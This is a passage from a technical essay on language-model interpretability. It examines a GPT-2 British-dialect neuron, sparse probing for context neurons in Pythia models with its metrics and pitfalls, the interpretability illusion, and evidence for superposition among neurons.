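*The Dialect Tax* (2026) shows why this is plausible. It compared texts in African American English with versions in standard American English, using several tokenizers including GPT-2's. The African American English versions needed about 7 more tokens per 100 words on average. So the two dialects differ in their tokens as well as their words, and a first-layer neuron could detect the difference. If one does, its top tokens might well have looked like a racial stereotype, in which case R1 or Gibson would have removed it. We therefore can't tell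 from the catalogue whether British versus American is the only dialect contrast in the layer.

The exclusions weren't entirely consistent either. Neuron 198, the law-enforcement neuron, has "racial" and "welfare" among its top tokens, next to "violent" and "felony".

Some of R1's labels are unreliable. R1 cited the token "Reuters" to justify the label "News Reporting" for neuron 2361, and "mana" to justify "Card Game Mechanics" for neuron 1784, but neither token is in the corresponding neuron's list. R1 also called neuron 1292 a coherent "Health and Nutrition" neuron, although its top tokens include "immigrants", "coins", "rivers" and "Mountains". These may belong with "protein" and "income" because people count or measure all of them.

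The strong correlation that Gibson found between predicted and actual contributions shows that the listed tokens really do push the neuron up or down, but not that "Health and Nutrition" is a good summary of them. Checking the labels would require running each neuron on texts that fit its label and texts that don't. Gibson published this kind of comparison for four neurons (300, 508, 1498 and 1710), mainly to test the formula, with one text of each sort per neuron.

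### Dialect, country or topic?

Gibson labelled neuron 704 "Commonwealth vs American English", but R1 labelled it "UK Culture and Governance". R1's entry leaves out the tokens that lower the neuron's pre-activation, and the top 50 tokens alone fit both labels. By a rough count, 27 of them are British spellings or parts of them, like "colour", and 17 are names of places, nationalities or institutions, like "BBC" and "NHS".

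The bottom 50 tokens support Gibson's label. About 32 are American spellings or pieces of them, such as "flavor", which a neuron about British government would be unlikely to respond to. Only six refer to American places or politics.

Some of the top tokens, such as "recogn", "emphas" and "organis", are the beginnings of words like "recognise". "Recognize" is a single token in GPT-2's vocabulary, whereas the British spelling seems to need at least two. "Recogn" is therefore good evidence of British spelling, even though the American spelling starts with the same letters. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, compared 1,813 pairs of American and British forms and found that tokenizers generally use fewer tokens for the American one.

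Other neurons in the layer also suggest that neuron 704 responds to more than British subject matter. R1 labelled neuron 1939 "UK News and Culture", and its top tokens include "London", "Brexit", "Corbyn" and "NHS" but no distinctively British spellings. Neuron 1408 combines "favour" and "centre" with "goals", "squad" and "penalty", so it probably responds to British writing about football.

"Not American" might describe neuron 704 more accurately than "Commonwealth". Its top tokens include "Sydney" and "Melbourne", but also "Dublin" and "€", and Ireland is not in the Commonwealth.

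It makes sense for a model to combine spellings with names, because both help to predict spelling. Nielsen, Kirov and Roark (2023), in *Spelling convention sensitivity in neural language models*, looked for words with distinct British and American spellings in OpenWebText and counted every pair within the same text. Both words were American in 79.7% of pairs, both were British in 11.5%, and 8.8% were mixed. If half the mixed pairs start with the British word, a word has about a 16% chance of being British overall, but a 72% chance if an earlier word in the text was British. "NHS" presumably raises the chance as well, so a neuron that was useful only for predicting spelling could respond to it.

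To separate dialect from country, we could use texts where they disagree, such as an article about Texas with British spelling and an article about London with American spelling:

| Text | Dialect detector | Country detector | Neuron that adds both |
|---|---|---|---|
| British spelling, about London | active | active | most active |
| British spelling, about Texas | active | inactive | in between |
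| American spelling, about London | inactive | active | in between |
| American spelling, about Texas | inactive | inactive | least active |

The token contributions predict the last column, because both "colour" and "London" raise the neuron's pre-activation. Since contributions add up, changing the spelling should shift the pre-activation by about the same amount in both articles. The test would show how much spelling and place names each matter in realistic text. An article about London may mention the city ten times and contain only one word like "colour", so place names could have more influence than the token lists suggest.

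A further test could use sentences with no topic connected to any country. Nielsen and colleagues wrote sentences like this to test models. They mention words without using them, as in "My preferred words are realise, centre, and tree." If a text made up of such sentences activates neuron 704 when the spellings are British but not when they are American, British spelling alone is enough to activate it.

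It would also be useful to set the contributions of all names to zero and see whether the rest of neuron 704's contributions still separate British from American texts. Nayeem and Rafiei similarly built a dialect classifier that ignores phrases containing names, and it still told BBC articles from HuffPost articles 93% of the time. A simpler test, which requires no new text, would compare the two contributions in each of the 1,813 pairs.

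Gibson reports none of these tests. The evidence so far best supports calling 704 a dialect neuron that also uses names as clues.

### Why do two neurons respond to the same words?

The catalogue gives neurons 300 and 704 a single entry with one list of top tokens, so the averaging heads should raise and lower their activations together. But according to Gibson's February 2025 post, their output vectors point in opposite directions. When both are active, each at least partly cancels what the other adds to the residual stream.

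They presumably don't cancel completely, since the pair would then be useless. Gibson suggests that the partial cancellation stops their total output from getting too large. For example, suppose that the output vectors are exact opposites, that neuron 704 needs an input 1 higher than neuron 300 to become active, and that the nonlinearity just sets negative numbers to zero:

| Input to the pair | Activation of 300 | Activation of 704 | Net output |
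|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

These numbers are invented, but they show how the pair's output could rise as British words become more frequent and then level off, which a single neuron's output can't do. Later layers would then receive about the same signal from ordinary British prose as from the price lists full of "£" signs, even though the price lists produce a much larger input.

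Alternatively, the two neurons might usually be active on different words. The token contributions are calculated with "the" as the current token, and they leave out what the current token and the heads that read nearby words add to the pre-activation. In a British text, neuron 300 might be active on some words and neuron 704 on others. They would then rarely cancel each other out, and might have quite different effects on the model's predictions.

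We could tell these explanations apart by recording both activations over a few British texts. If Gibson's suggestion is right, both should often be active at the same token, and the biases in the model's weights would show whether the two have different thresholds.

### What can word counts capture of style?

Distant text affects a first-layer neuron almost entirely through a weighted count of its tokens. This count can capture a lot about style, since contractions suggest informal writing and "hath" suggests old prose. Punctuation tokens count too. A full stop followed by a dash, which is common in nineteenth-century books, raises the activation of neuron 2533.

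Capital letters carry a little information about grammar. GPT-2 has different tokens for "but" and "But", and the capitalised one usually starts a sentence. Neuron 2421 responds to the capitalised tokens "But", "And", "So", "Why" and "Yet". These suggest a style of argument in which sentences often start with conjunctions or question words, though R1 labelled the neuron "Societal Debate".

Word endings let a neuron generalise to unfamiliar words. The token "isation" raises neuron 704 and "izations" lowers it, so an invented word like "blimpisation" would probably count as British. However, Nielsen and colleagues found that T5, a larger model of a different design, did not reliably keep spelling consistent for invented words. That result may not hold for GPT-2 Small, and a neuron can carry information that a model's final predictions don't reflect.

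However, many features of style depend on how words combine. British writers say "at the weekend" where Americans say "on the weekend", but the individual words are common in both dialects. Nayeem and Rafiei's classifier can use this difference because it counts sequences of two to five words. The first layer's attention heads can't use it because they could only average over "at" and "weekend" separately, not over the phrase.

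The averaging heads mostly ignore word order, so shuffling the last few hundred words of a Victorian novel would probably leave neuron 2533 about as active as before.

The heads only compute a weighted average of the tokens, but this keeps some information about order because recent tokens have more weight. *Positional kernels of attention heads* describes neuron 1121, which opening brackets push up and closing brackets push down by the same amount before this weighting. After an opening bracket, the neuron's input from the heads is positive. A closing bracket then outweighs the opening one because it is more recent, so the input becomes slightly negative. The input therefore roughly indicates whether the current word is inside brackets.

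## How does probing find context neurons?

In sparse probing, a researcher chooses a label, such as "French text", and searches a model for the few neurons that best predict it. Gibson's catalogue was made the other way round, by starting with neurons and looking for a label to fit each one. Sparse probing needs only labelled text and recorded activations, so it works on the Pythia models, where rotary position embeddings make token contributions hard to calculate. However, it can only find features that someone has thought to label.

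A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a label from a model's internal activations. Gurnee and colleagues limited each probe to at most k neurons, often just one. They used these probes to look for more than 100 features in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

### Training a probe

To look for a French neuron in one layer of Pythia 70M, we collect passages in several languages and label each one 1 if it is French and 0 if it isn't. We run the model on every passage and record the activation of each neuron in the layer. Then we choose k neurons and fit a logistic regression, which computes

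score = b + w₁ × a₁ + … + wₖ × aₖ

from the activations a₁ to aₖ. The probe predicts French if the score is positive. Training sets the weights w and the constant b so that the predictions match the labels as well as possible. We then test the probe on passages that we kept out of training.

With k = 1, the probe has only one weight, so it acts as a threshold. It predicts French whenever the neuron's activation is above a certain level (or below it, if the weight is negative). If the probe works well on new passages, that one neuron separates French from the other languages.

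Gurnee and colleagues did this for every layer of every model, using ten collections of labelled text. Three concern context: European Parliament proceedings in nine languages, GitHub files in nine programming languages, and documents from nine parts of the Pile, such as Wikipedia and US patents. The rest cover properties like parts of speech, LaTeX formatting and the occupations of people named in the text. The researchers turned each feature into a yes-or-no question, such as whether a passage is in French, so only about one in nine parliamentary passages was a positive example.

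### Precision, recall and F1

Simply counting correct answers is a poor way to score such a probe. If one passage in nine is French, a probe that always answers "not French" is right 89% of the time. Gurnee and colleagues therefore used three other measures:

precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives)

recall = true positives / (true positives + false negatives)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

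Precision is the share of the probe's positive predictions that are correct, and recall is the share of actual positive cases that it detects. F1 combines them into a single score that is low if either one is low. A probe with a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.1 has an F1 of 0.18, while the ordinary average is 0.55.

Suppose a neuron is active on 950 of 1,000 German tokens and 40 of 1,000 English ones. If we treat activity as a prediction of German, recall is 950/1,000, or 0.95, and precision is 950/990, or about 0.96. F1 is about 0.95.

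When F1 is mediocre, the balance between precision and recall can suggest what the neuron responds to instead. High recall with low precision often means that the label is too narrow. In Pythia 6.9B, for example, a probe for passive verbs found a neuron that activates on every passive verb and on the prepositions next to them. Low recall with high precision means that the label is too broad. A probe for verbs in general found a neuron that activates on most verbs but not on passive ones. A neuron for Romance languages would have high recall and low precision as a detector of French, but so would a polysemantic neuron that responds to French and to something unrelated. Telling them apart requires looking at the text that activates them.

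### Choosing the neurons

Each layer of Pythia 70M has 2,048 neurons. Testing each one alone is easy, but there are about 2 million pairs and 300 trillion sets of five, so probes that use several neurons need a shortcut for choosing them.

The simplest shortcut is to compare class means. If a neuron's average activation is 0.8 on French passages and 0.1 on the others, its score is 0.7, and we keep the k neurons with the largest differences. This takes almost no time, but it scores each neuron separately, so it may choose several that carry the same information.

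Adaptive thresholding takes the other neurons into account. It trains a probe on many neurons, keeps those with the largest weights, trains a new probe on them, and repeats until only k are left. Gurnee and colleagues used it when they wanted results for a wide range of k.

For small k, they also used an algorithm that searches for the best set of k neurons and can prove that no other set is better. They gave it only the 50 neurons with the largest differences in means, so the proof doesn't cover sets that include other neurons. They also stopped it after a minute, often before it had finished.

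They compared several methods on the same tasks. The scores below are averages over models and features, using the best layer for each:

| Method | F1 with 1 neuron | F1 with 8 neurons | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | 0.573 | 0.755 | 0.3 |
| Difference of class means | 0.832 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| Largest weights in a probe on many neurons | 0.818 | 0.906 | 7.8 |
| Provably optimal search | 0.831 | 0.902 | 53.0 |

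The difference of means did as well as any other method for one neuron and only slightly worse for eight. This is convenient because a search for context neurons usually starts with one neuron (k = 1). Random neurons score surprisingly high, which affects how we interpret a successful probe.

Probing can also miss neurons that duplicate one another. In GPT-2 Small, the averaging heads raise and lower the activations of neurons 300 and 704 together. A one-neuron probe for British English would return at most one of them, and a two-neuron probe might ignore the second because it adds little information. Gurnee and colleagues suggest removing the neurons already found and probing again.

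### What averaging over a passage hides

A probe for a part of speech can use the activation at a single token. But a context covers hundreds of tokens, and a researcher doesn't know beforehand which of them will activate a context neuron. Gurnee and colleagues therefore averaged each neuron's activation over the whole passage, usually 512 tokens, and trained the probe on the averages.

The average doesn't show which tokens are responsible. A neuron that responds only to French nouns or only to French verbs would have a high average on French text. Many of the code neurons in the study are inactive inside comments, which the average over a file also doesn't show.

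Averaging can also make a weak neuron look strong. Suppose a neuron is either on or off, and is on for 30% of French tokens and 10% of other tokens. With equal numbers of each, its F1 on single tokens is only 0.43. But over 512 tokens, its average will be close to 0.30 for French and 0.10 for other languages, with a random variation of about 0.02 if the tokens are independent. A threshold of 0.20 would then classify almost every passage correctly. Real tokens aren't independent, so the improvement would be smaller, but it could still be large.

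The most serious problem is that a neuron can pass this test without any information about context. A neuron in layer 0 of Pythia receives none, but if it responds to "le" and "est", its average activation will be higher on French passages than on English ones, and a probe could score well with it. The researcher's averaging would make a token feature look contextual.

To rule this out, we need to compare the same token in different contexts. If a neuron is active on "table" in French but not in English, the token alone can't explain the difference.

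### The French, Go and patent neurons

Gurnee and colleagues made this comparison for the neurons they had found with probes. They recorded activations at every token, averaged them for each token in each context, and sorted the tokens by how much the averages differed between contexts.

The clearest example is the Go neuron in Pythia 1B, 1B.L6.N3108 (neuron 3108 in layer 6). Because it is active on "return" only in Go code, it can't be a token neuron or a neuron for programming in general. This suggests that one use of such neurons is to signal to later layers which sense of an ambiguous token applies.

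The other two main examples are a French neuron in Pythia 70M and a neuron in Pythia 6.9B that responds to documents from the US patent office. The study shows 21 more neurons, for natural languages in the 70M model, programming languages in the 1B model and parts of the Pile in the 6.9B model. Setting such a neuron to zero harmed the model's predictions mostly in the neuron's own context.

The labels call for some caution because each collection has its own bias. All the French passages came from one parliament, so the probe alone can't distinguish French from French political speech. An automatic tool labelled the code, and the researchers kept only files it labelled with more than 90% confidence. They also skipped the first 50 tokens of each file, which often contain a licence in English. Scores were lowest for HTML and XML, probably because these files contain a lot of ordinary text.

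"US patent" is the least specific of the three labels. Patents have a legal style, a technical subject and a standard layout, and the neuron might respond to any one of these or to a mixture. We could test it on legal contracts and engineering manuals, just as we could test neuron 704 on an article about Texas with British spelling to help separate dialect from country.

### Base rates and negative examples

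In the German example, half of the tokens were German. Real text is rarely so balanced. Suppose we take the same neuron and change only the share of German, assuming that it is active on 4% of all other tokens:

| Share of German | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 11% | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| 1% | 0.19 | 0.95 | 0.32 |

In the last row, 1,000 of the 100,000 tokens are German, and the neuron is active on 950 of them. It is also active on 3,960 of the 99,000 other tokens, so only about a fifth of the tokens it is active on are German. To reach a precision of 0.95 here, it could be active on only about one in 2,000 of the other tokens.

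A high F1 on a balanced dataset shows that the neuron separates the two classes well, but the label may not explain most of what the neuron does in ordinary text.

While probing for the titles of scientific papers, Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron with an F1 above 0.95. But less than half of its activations were on paper titles. The rest were on section titles, so "title" would have been a better label. The F1 was still high because most tokens in a paper are in neither kind of title. A random sample of negative examples therefore contained few section titles, and the neuron's activity on them hardly affected the score.

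The remedy is to choose negative examples that resemble the positive ones. Gurnee and colleagues illustrate this with a probe for politicians. If all the examples are people's names, a neuron that responds to anything political will look like a politician neuron. If the negative examples are random tokens, so will a neuron that responds to any person, because few random tokens are names. A French probe with only English negatives could similarly return a neuron that responds to all foreign languages. The parliamentary data makes this less likely because it includes Spanish, Italian and Portuguese.

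The choice of measure for scoring a neuron also matters. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested 18 measures of how well a label fits a neuron in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*. They started with a correct label and made it worse, either by removing it from half of the examples that had it or by adding it to enough random other examples to double the total. A good measure should give the worse label a lower score in both cases. F1 passed both tests, but precision alone and recall alone each failed one.

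Two other common measures, the difference of class means and AUC, also failed. The difference of class means is a good way to shortlist neurons, but this failure makes it a poor basis for a final verdict. AUC is the probability that a random positive example has a higher activation than a random negative one. Oikarinen and colleagues trace most failures to rare concepts. For example, our German neuron has an AUC of about 0.955 whether German makes up half of the text or 1%, so AUC doesn't reveal that most of the neuron's activity is on other text when German is rare.

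A perfect AUC may not be good evidence of a context neuron either. For a language task in Llama 3.1 8B, Arora and colleagues list a first-layer neuron with an AUC of 1.00 for English. Its automatically generated description is about tokens that mean "Answer" in various languages, not about English text.

### Do larger models use fewer neurons per feature?

Gurnee and colleagues reduced k, the number of neurons the probe uses, step by step from 256 to 1 to see how widely a feature is spread across neurons. If one neuron predicts the label nearly as well as 256 do, the feature is sparse. If performance falls steadily as k shrinks, many neurons each carry part of the information.

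On average, features were sparser in larger models. Features for programming languages and facts about people became sparser with size, but those for parts of speech and compound words changed little. Some of the simplest features, such as whether a token contains a capital letter, were if anything sparser in the smallest models.

Gurnee and colleagues propose two explanations with opposite effects. Larger models have room for rarer features, so a feature with no dedicated neuron in a small model may get one in a large model. But larger models can also split a feature. A small model might have one neuron for text in capitals, while a large one has separate neurons for abbreviations, Python constants and online shouting. A one-neuron probe for capitals would then do worse in the larger model, even though that model represents capitals in more detail.

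Feature splitting makes low scores hard to interpret. If one neuron predicts "program code" badly but eight predict it well, the feature may be in superposition, or the model may have a separate neuron for each of eight programming languages. We can distinguish the two cases by checking whether the neurons are active together. If each language has its own neuron, a Go file should activate only one of them.

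Model size also affects the search. Pythia 6.9B has about 43 times as many neurons as Pythia 70M, so its best neuron comes from a much larger pool, which alone could explain some of the increase in one-neuron scores. Even Pythia 70M, the smallest model, has a French neuron, but according to Gurnee and colleagues, some contextual features have a single neuron of their own only in larger models. Failing to find a context neuron in a small model is therefore weak evidence that larger models lack one.

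Some features needed many neurons in every case. When Gurnee and colleagues probed for false statements, accuracy kept improving until the probe used about 1,024 neurons, when it reached 90% in the best layer. They suspect that the probe was detecting the model's reaction to an unexpected word rather than falsehood itself.

The design of the model may matter as well as its size. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has many small MLP blocks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, compared six such models with six dense models, which have no separate experts, using probes with between 1 and 64 neurons. Probes scored higher on the mixture-of-experts models, and the gap was largest for single-neuron probes, whose F1 on those models was often nearly perfect. Scores were higher for OLMoE-1B-7B, which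 uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters on each token, than for the dense OLMo-7B, which uses all of its parameters. They also tended to be higher for models that sent each token to a smaller share of their experts.

Herbst and colleagues conclude that routing reduces polysemanticity. This is plausible, but their method favours the mixture-of-experts models in two ways. They tested each expert only on tokens that the router had sent to it, so the tokens were already partly sorted. They also reported the best expert for each concept, and by the dimensions they list, OLMoE has about three times as many neurons to choose from as OLMo-7B. The comparison is even weaker evidence about context neurons, because the 58 concepts were properties like "noun", "inside a loop" and "contains a digit", and included no languages, dialects or subjects.

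### Probing sparse autoencoders

Since 2023, researchers have used sparse probing mainly to evaluate sparse autoencoders. The method is the same, except that the probe uses the autoencoder's learned directions, or latents, instead of neurons. If a single latent predicts well whether text is French, the autoencoder has isolated that concept.

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) made this kind of probing one of eight tests for comparing autoencoders in *SAEBench*. Their 35 probing tasks include identifying the language of European Parliament text and the programming language of GitHub files. They also average activations over each passage. They chose latents, the autoencoder's counterparts to neurons, by difference of means because this method is simple and works about as well as more complex ones.

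On Gemma 2 2B, which is larger than the smaller models in the Pythia study, every autoencoder tested beat the 0.65 scored by probes on single coordinates of the residual stream. This is a weak baseline because the residual stream has no privileged basis, so there is little reason to expect a single coordinate to represent French. MLP neurons would have been a fairer comparison. The autoencoders' scores also fell within a narrow range, so the test did little to distinguish between types of autoencoder.

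In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether adding probes on sparse autoencoder latents helps someone who already has ordinary probes. For each of 113 classification tasks on Gemma 2 9B, they chose the method that did best on validation data and then measured it on new data. With plenty of balanced data, they chose probes on latents for only 14 tasks, and adding these probes slightly lowered average performance. The added probes didn't help on average with scarce or unbalanced data either. But an ordinary probe can use the whole residual stream, so this result is about accuracy, not whether a neuron or a latent is the better unit for a contextual feature.

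Results for smaller models are similarly mixed. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) trained one-latent probes on GPT-2 autoencoders of different sizes and found that the best size depended on the dataset. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested a new training method on Pythia 160M, using 113 tasks and up to five latents. The method did not concentrate concepts into fewer latents, and its AUC with five latents was about 0.004 lower than the standard method's. Sparse probing still remains a routine test. *Beyond SAEs* (October 2026), for example, reports results for the top one and top five latents.

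### Does the model use what a probe finds?

The standard objection to probing is that it can show that information is present but not that the model uses it. A powerful enough probe might even compute the information itself. Gurnee and colleagues give the extreme example of using GPT-3 to probe another model's token embeddings. GPT-3 could recognise almost any feature of the text, whether or not the other model represents it.

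A probe might learn to identify French text itself instead of finding a neuron that already does. One reply is that a sparse probe is too simple for this. A probe on one neuron can only set a threshold on that neuron's activation, so if the threshold separates French text from other text, the model must already have computed the difference.

This is a good answer to the worry about powerful probes, but it is weaker for contextual features, because averaging 512 positions into one number is a substantial computation done by the researcher rather than the model. The token-by-token comparison avoids this problem. When 1B.L6.N3108 is active on "return" in Go but not in Python, the model itself has already combined information from other positions.

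Even then, the model may not use the neuron's output to identify Go. Attention makes information about context widely available in a transformer. French and English passages contain different words, so a head that averages over recent tokens produces different vectors for them, and almost any neuron that receives those vectors will activate slightly differently in the two languages. This could be one reason random neurons scored as well as they did. A modest probe score is therefore weak evidence that a neuron has anything to do with a context. A score near 1 is much better evidence that training has devoted the neuron to that context, but it is still a correlation.

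Gurnee and colleagues accept that probing gives limited insight into causes, and their own results include an example. Their probes found neurons that predicted a person's gender, a person's occupation, or whether the person was alive. Removing individual neurons of this kind hardly changed how well the model classified people by these properties. Other neurons may have carried the same information, or the model may have computed the answer in an earlier layer and these neurons only responded to it.

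## Does one neuron stand for one feature?

Activation analysis can reveal features that nobody thought to label, whereas training a probe requires labels in advance. We run the model on a lot of text, record how active a neuron is on every token, and work out what the tokens that activate it have in common. This can also show whether a neuron found by probing responds to anything else. Many neurons that look dedicated to one phrase also respond to many others.

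### Reading a neuron's activations

The simplest way to study a neuron is to list the texts on which it is most active. But the top 20 examples out of millions are extreme cases. For neuron 704 in GPT-2 Small, they are mostly price lists rather than ordinary British prose. Gurnee and colleagues give a worse example, neuron 111 in layer 1 of Pythia 70M (70M.L1.N111). In 16 of its top 20 examples from 10 billion tokens of the Pile, it activates on the "he" in German words that start with "Schönhe". Someone who looked only at the top examples would think the neuron detects these German words and miss that it also responds to "prime factors".

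Another method is to average a neuron's activation for each token in the vocabulary, which takes ordinary occurrences into account. Gurnee and colleagues had found neurons that responded to the names of athletes in particular sports. The averages showed that most of these neurons respond to any word about the sport. The exception was the ice hockey neuron, which seems to respond to Canada.

In layer 0 of Pythia, a neuron's average activation on each token describes the neuron completely, because its activation on a given token never changes. For a context neuron, this average can be misleading. The word "whilst" occurs mostly in British text, so neuron 704 would have a high average on it even if "whilst" itself contributed nothing. The average for "the" mixes British and American texts and hides the difference between them. We can avoid both problems by averaging separately for each context,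 as Gurnee and colleagues did for "return" in different programming languages.

We can also plot one histogram of activations for text that has the property and another for text that doesn't, which shows how much the two overlap, as averages cannot. (Gurnee and colleagues often plot pre-activations instead, because GELU squeezes strongly negative values into a tall spike near zero.) However, rare features don't show up in a histogram. Suppose a neuron is active on 3 million of 300 million tokens, and 30 of those activations are on one unrelated phrase. They would be invisible in the histogram, and a random sample of 1,000 of the neuron's activations would have only a 1% chance of including one. A list of top examples might reveal the phrase, but only if it activates the neuron strongly.

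Finally, researchers can give the top examples to a language model and ask it to describe what they share. They often score the description by having a model use it to predict the neuron's activations, then comparing the predictions with the real activations. This method is fast enough to describe every neuron in a model, but a description can only be as good as the examples. The method also usually assumes that there is one thing to describe. OpenAI had listed neuron 3815 in layer 47 of GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, as possibly monosemantic, but *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (Kopf, Feldhus et al., 2025) found that it responds to several things, including numbers and indefinite articles.

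### The interpretability illusion

Top examples also depend on which texts we search. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, studied BERT, a language model from Google that turns a sentence into a vector of 768 numbers. They treated each number as a neuron and looked for the sentences that gave it the highest values. For neuron 221, the answer changed with the dataset:

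| Source of the sentences | What the top sentences had in common |
|---|---|
| Questions from Quora | asking what a song means |
| Wikipedia passages | historical events, starting with a date |
| Novels | a character taking something out of a pocket or bag |

Any one of these rows would have been a convincing interpretation by itself.

To see how common this was, they took the top ten sentences for each of 25 randomly chosen neurons and asked two annotators to look for a pattern. The annotators didn't know whether they were looking at top sentences or random ones. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets of top sentences, but in only 14% of the random sets. So the patterns were mostly real, but a neuron had 2.5 different patterns on average across four datasets.

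Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion mainly to two properties of BERT's vectors. Sentences from different datasets lie in different regions, so the furthest sentences in any direction come from a different region for each dataset. Nearby sentences also tend to have similar meanings, so the top ten are often alike because they are close together, even if the direction itself means nothing. Some annotators were also much quicker than others to see a pattern.

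They did find some directions with a more general meaning. They sorted sentences into five groups by activation and checked whether each token became steadily more or less common from one group to the next. This was true for 23% to 30% of neuron–token pairs in any one dataset, compared with 1.7% by chance. It was true in all four datasets for only about 2% of pairs, though chance would produce almost none.

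These "neurons" are coordinates of BERT's final hidden state, which has no privileged basis, and random directions produced the illusion just as often. The percentages therefore don't apply to MLP neurons, but MLP neurons can produce the same illusion, as the "Schönhe" examples show. Neuron 704 would probably look like a feature for law if its top examples came from British court reports, and like a feature for football if they came from match reports.

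Gibson's label for neuron 704 is less vulnerable to this problem, because the token contributions come almost entirely from the weights. But they don't show which British texts will activate the neuron most, and they leave out any other input that might activate it.

### Three neurons for "social security"

Gurnee and colleagues first noticed the unrelated phrases while probing for 21 compound words, such as "social security", "prime factors" and "credit card". They chose pairs of words that mean something quite different together than apart. For each compound, they collected 2,000 short texts that ended with it, 4,000 that ended with its first word followed by a different word, and 4,000 that ended with a different word followed by its second word. A neuron that responded only to "social" or only to "security" would therefore fail to single out the compound.

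Many single neurons passed the test almost perfectly, but the test contained no other phrases. When the researchers ran the same neurons on ordinary text, each one responded to many unrelated phrases. For example, 70M.L1.N111 responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven".

A neuron that activates on several phrases can't identify any one of them alone, but a few such neurons together can. In one layer of a Pythia model, Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons that all activate on "social security". Each also activates on other phrases, sometimes more strongly. When they added the three activations, the total for "social security" was almost perfectly separated from the totals for all other token combinations they observed.

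The sum works because the neurons overlap on "social security" but on little else. These numbers are invented:

| Phrase | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| social security | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| credit card | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| side effects | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| living room | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

A threshold of 4.5 on the sum of the neurons' activations identifies "social security" every time, even though the phrase doesn't produce the highest activation in any single neuron. A later layer can compute this sum easily because each of its neurons already takes a weighted sum of earlier neurons' outputs to the residual stream.

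Sharing neurons like this lets a layer encode many more phrases than it has neurons. Suppose that each phrase activates three neurons and that no two phrases have more than one neuron in common. Each phrase then uses three pairs of neurons that no other phrase can use. A layer of Pythia 70M has 2,048 neurons, which form about 2.1 million pairs, so it could encode nearly 700,000 phrases, and each neuron would respond to about 1,000 of them. A real layer is unlikely to be this tidy, but the calculation shows why a neuron might respond to many unrelated phrases.

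Gurnee and colleagues believe this is the first example of superposition among the neurons of a real language model. The three neurons clearly detect the phrase together. Strictly, superposition also requires the layer to have more features than neurons. They argue that it does, but don't count the features. They point out that a model like GPT-3 can probably recognize more people's names than it has neurons, and most of those names are several tokens long.

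### Why phrases share neurons and contexts may not

Features that share neurons interfere in two ways. Suppose feature A adds 1 to a signal and an unrelated feature B accidentally adds 0.3. If only B is present, the model must ignore the 0.3. Gurnee and colleagues call this alternating interference, and a threshold at 0.5 removes it. If both are present, the signal is 1.3, and the model must treat it as an ordinary A, not an especially strong one. They call this simultaneous interference, which is harder to remove because GELU flattens low values but not high ones.

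Two phrases can't end at the same token, so they never interfere simultaneously. A phrase is also either present or absent, which leaves a wide gap for a threshold.

Contextual features can be common and can vary by degree, and both properties make interference harder to deal with. Two independent features that are each present on one token in 1,000 occur together on only one token in a million, but if each is present on a tenth of all tokens, as a common context might be, they occur together on one token in a hundred. And if a text can be 30% French, a signal of 0.3 might mean that the text is partly French or might be interference from something else, and no threshold would separate the two cases. So it may be worth giving an important context its own neuron.

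This argument is reasonable, but it doesn't apply equally to all contexts. French and German rarely occur together, so they could share neurons almost as easily as two phrases could. The argument is stronger for dialect, since British spelling can occur with almost any subject.

Contextual features can make it easier for other features to share neurons. Gurnee and colleagues imagine a layer in which each neuron represents one feature of Python code and one of romance novels. If the residual stream already contains information about which of the two the text is, later layers can use it to distinguish which feature activated the neuron.

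A neuron that seems dedicated to one context could have a hidden second use for a similar reason. A second feature would do the least harm if it were rare and almost never occurred in that context. For neuron 704, this might be a phrase found only in American legal documents, which we would be unlikely to come across by studying British text.

### Large weights and negative biases

Checking neurons one at a time for unrelated phrases is slow, so Gurnee and colleagues looked for a sign of superposition in the weights, using a simple model of how to recover one phrase from a space shared by many.

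Suppose that n phrases have to fit into two dimensions, and only one can be present at a time. We place their vectors evenly around a circle of radius r and give each phrase a neuron whose input weights are the phrase's own vector. When its phrase is present, the neuron's pre-activation is r² + b, where b is the bias. When the phrase next to it on the circle is present, the pre-activation is r² × cos(360°/n) + b. We want these to be 1 and 0, so

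r² × (1 − cos(360°/n)) = 1

b = −r² × cos(360°/n)

As the circle fills up, neighbouring phrases become more alike. The weights have to grow to magnify the difference between them, and the bias has to become more negative to cancel what they share:

| Phrases in two dimensions | Length of input weights | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.2 | −0.4 |
| 10 | 2.3 | −4.2 |
| 100 | 22.5 | −506 |

Gurnee and colleagues multiplied the length of each neuron's input weight vector by its bias in every layer of the seven Pythia models. The combination of large weights and negative biases was much more pronounced in the early layers. This is the main evidence for their estimate that the first quarter of a model's layers relies on superposition considerably more than the rest.

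However, the evidence is indirect. Every neuron in this construction responds to exactly one phrase, so the construction describes superposition in the residual stream that the neurons read from, not in the neurons themselves. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge this. They think the two kinds of superposition plausibly occur together, but accept that something else could explain the weights.

An alternative explanation is that any phrase detector needs a negative bias, whether or not its neuron also represents other features. If "social" and "security" each add 1 to the pre-activation, a bias of −1 keeps the neuron inactive unless both are present. The pattern may therefore show only that early layers contain many phrase detectors. It is also an average over thousands of neurons, so it doesn't show whether a particular one, such as a context neuron in the same layer, has a single meaning.

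### Directions instead of neurons

If a feature is spread over three neurons, it makes sense to look for the combination instead of the neurons. Sparse autoencoders try to find such combinations without labels. They approximate a vector of activations x as

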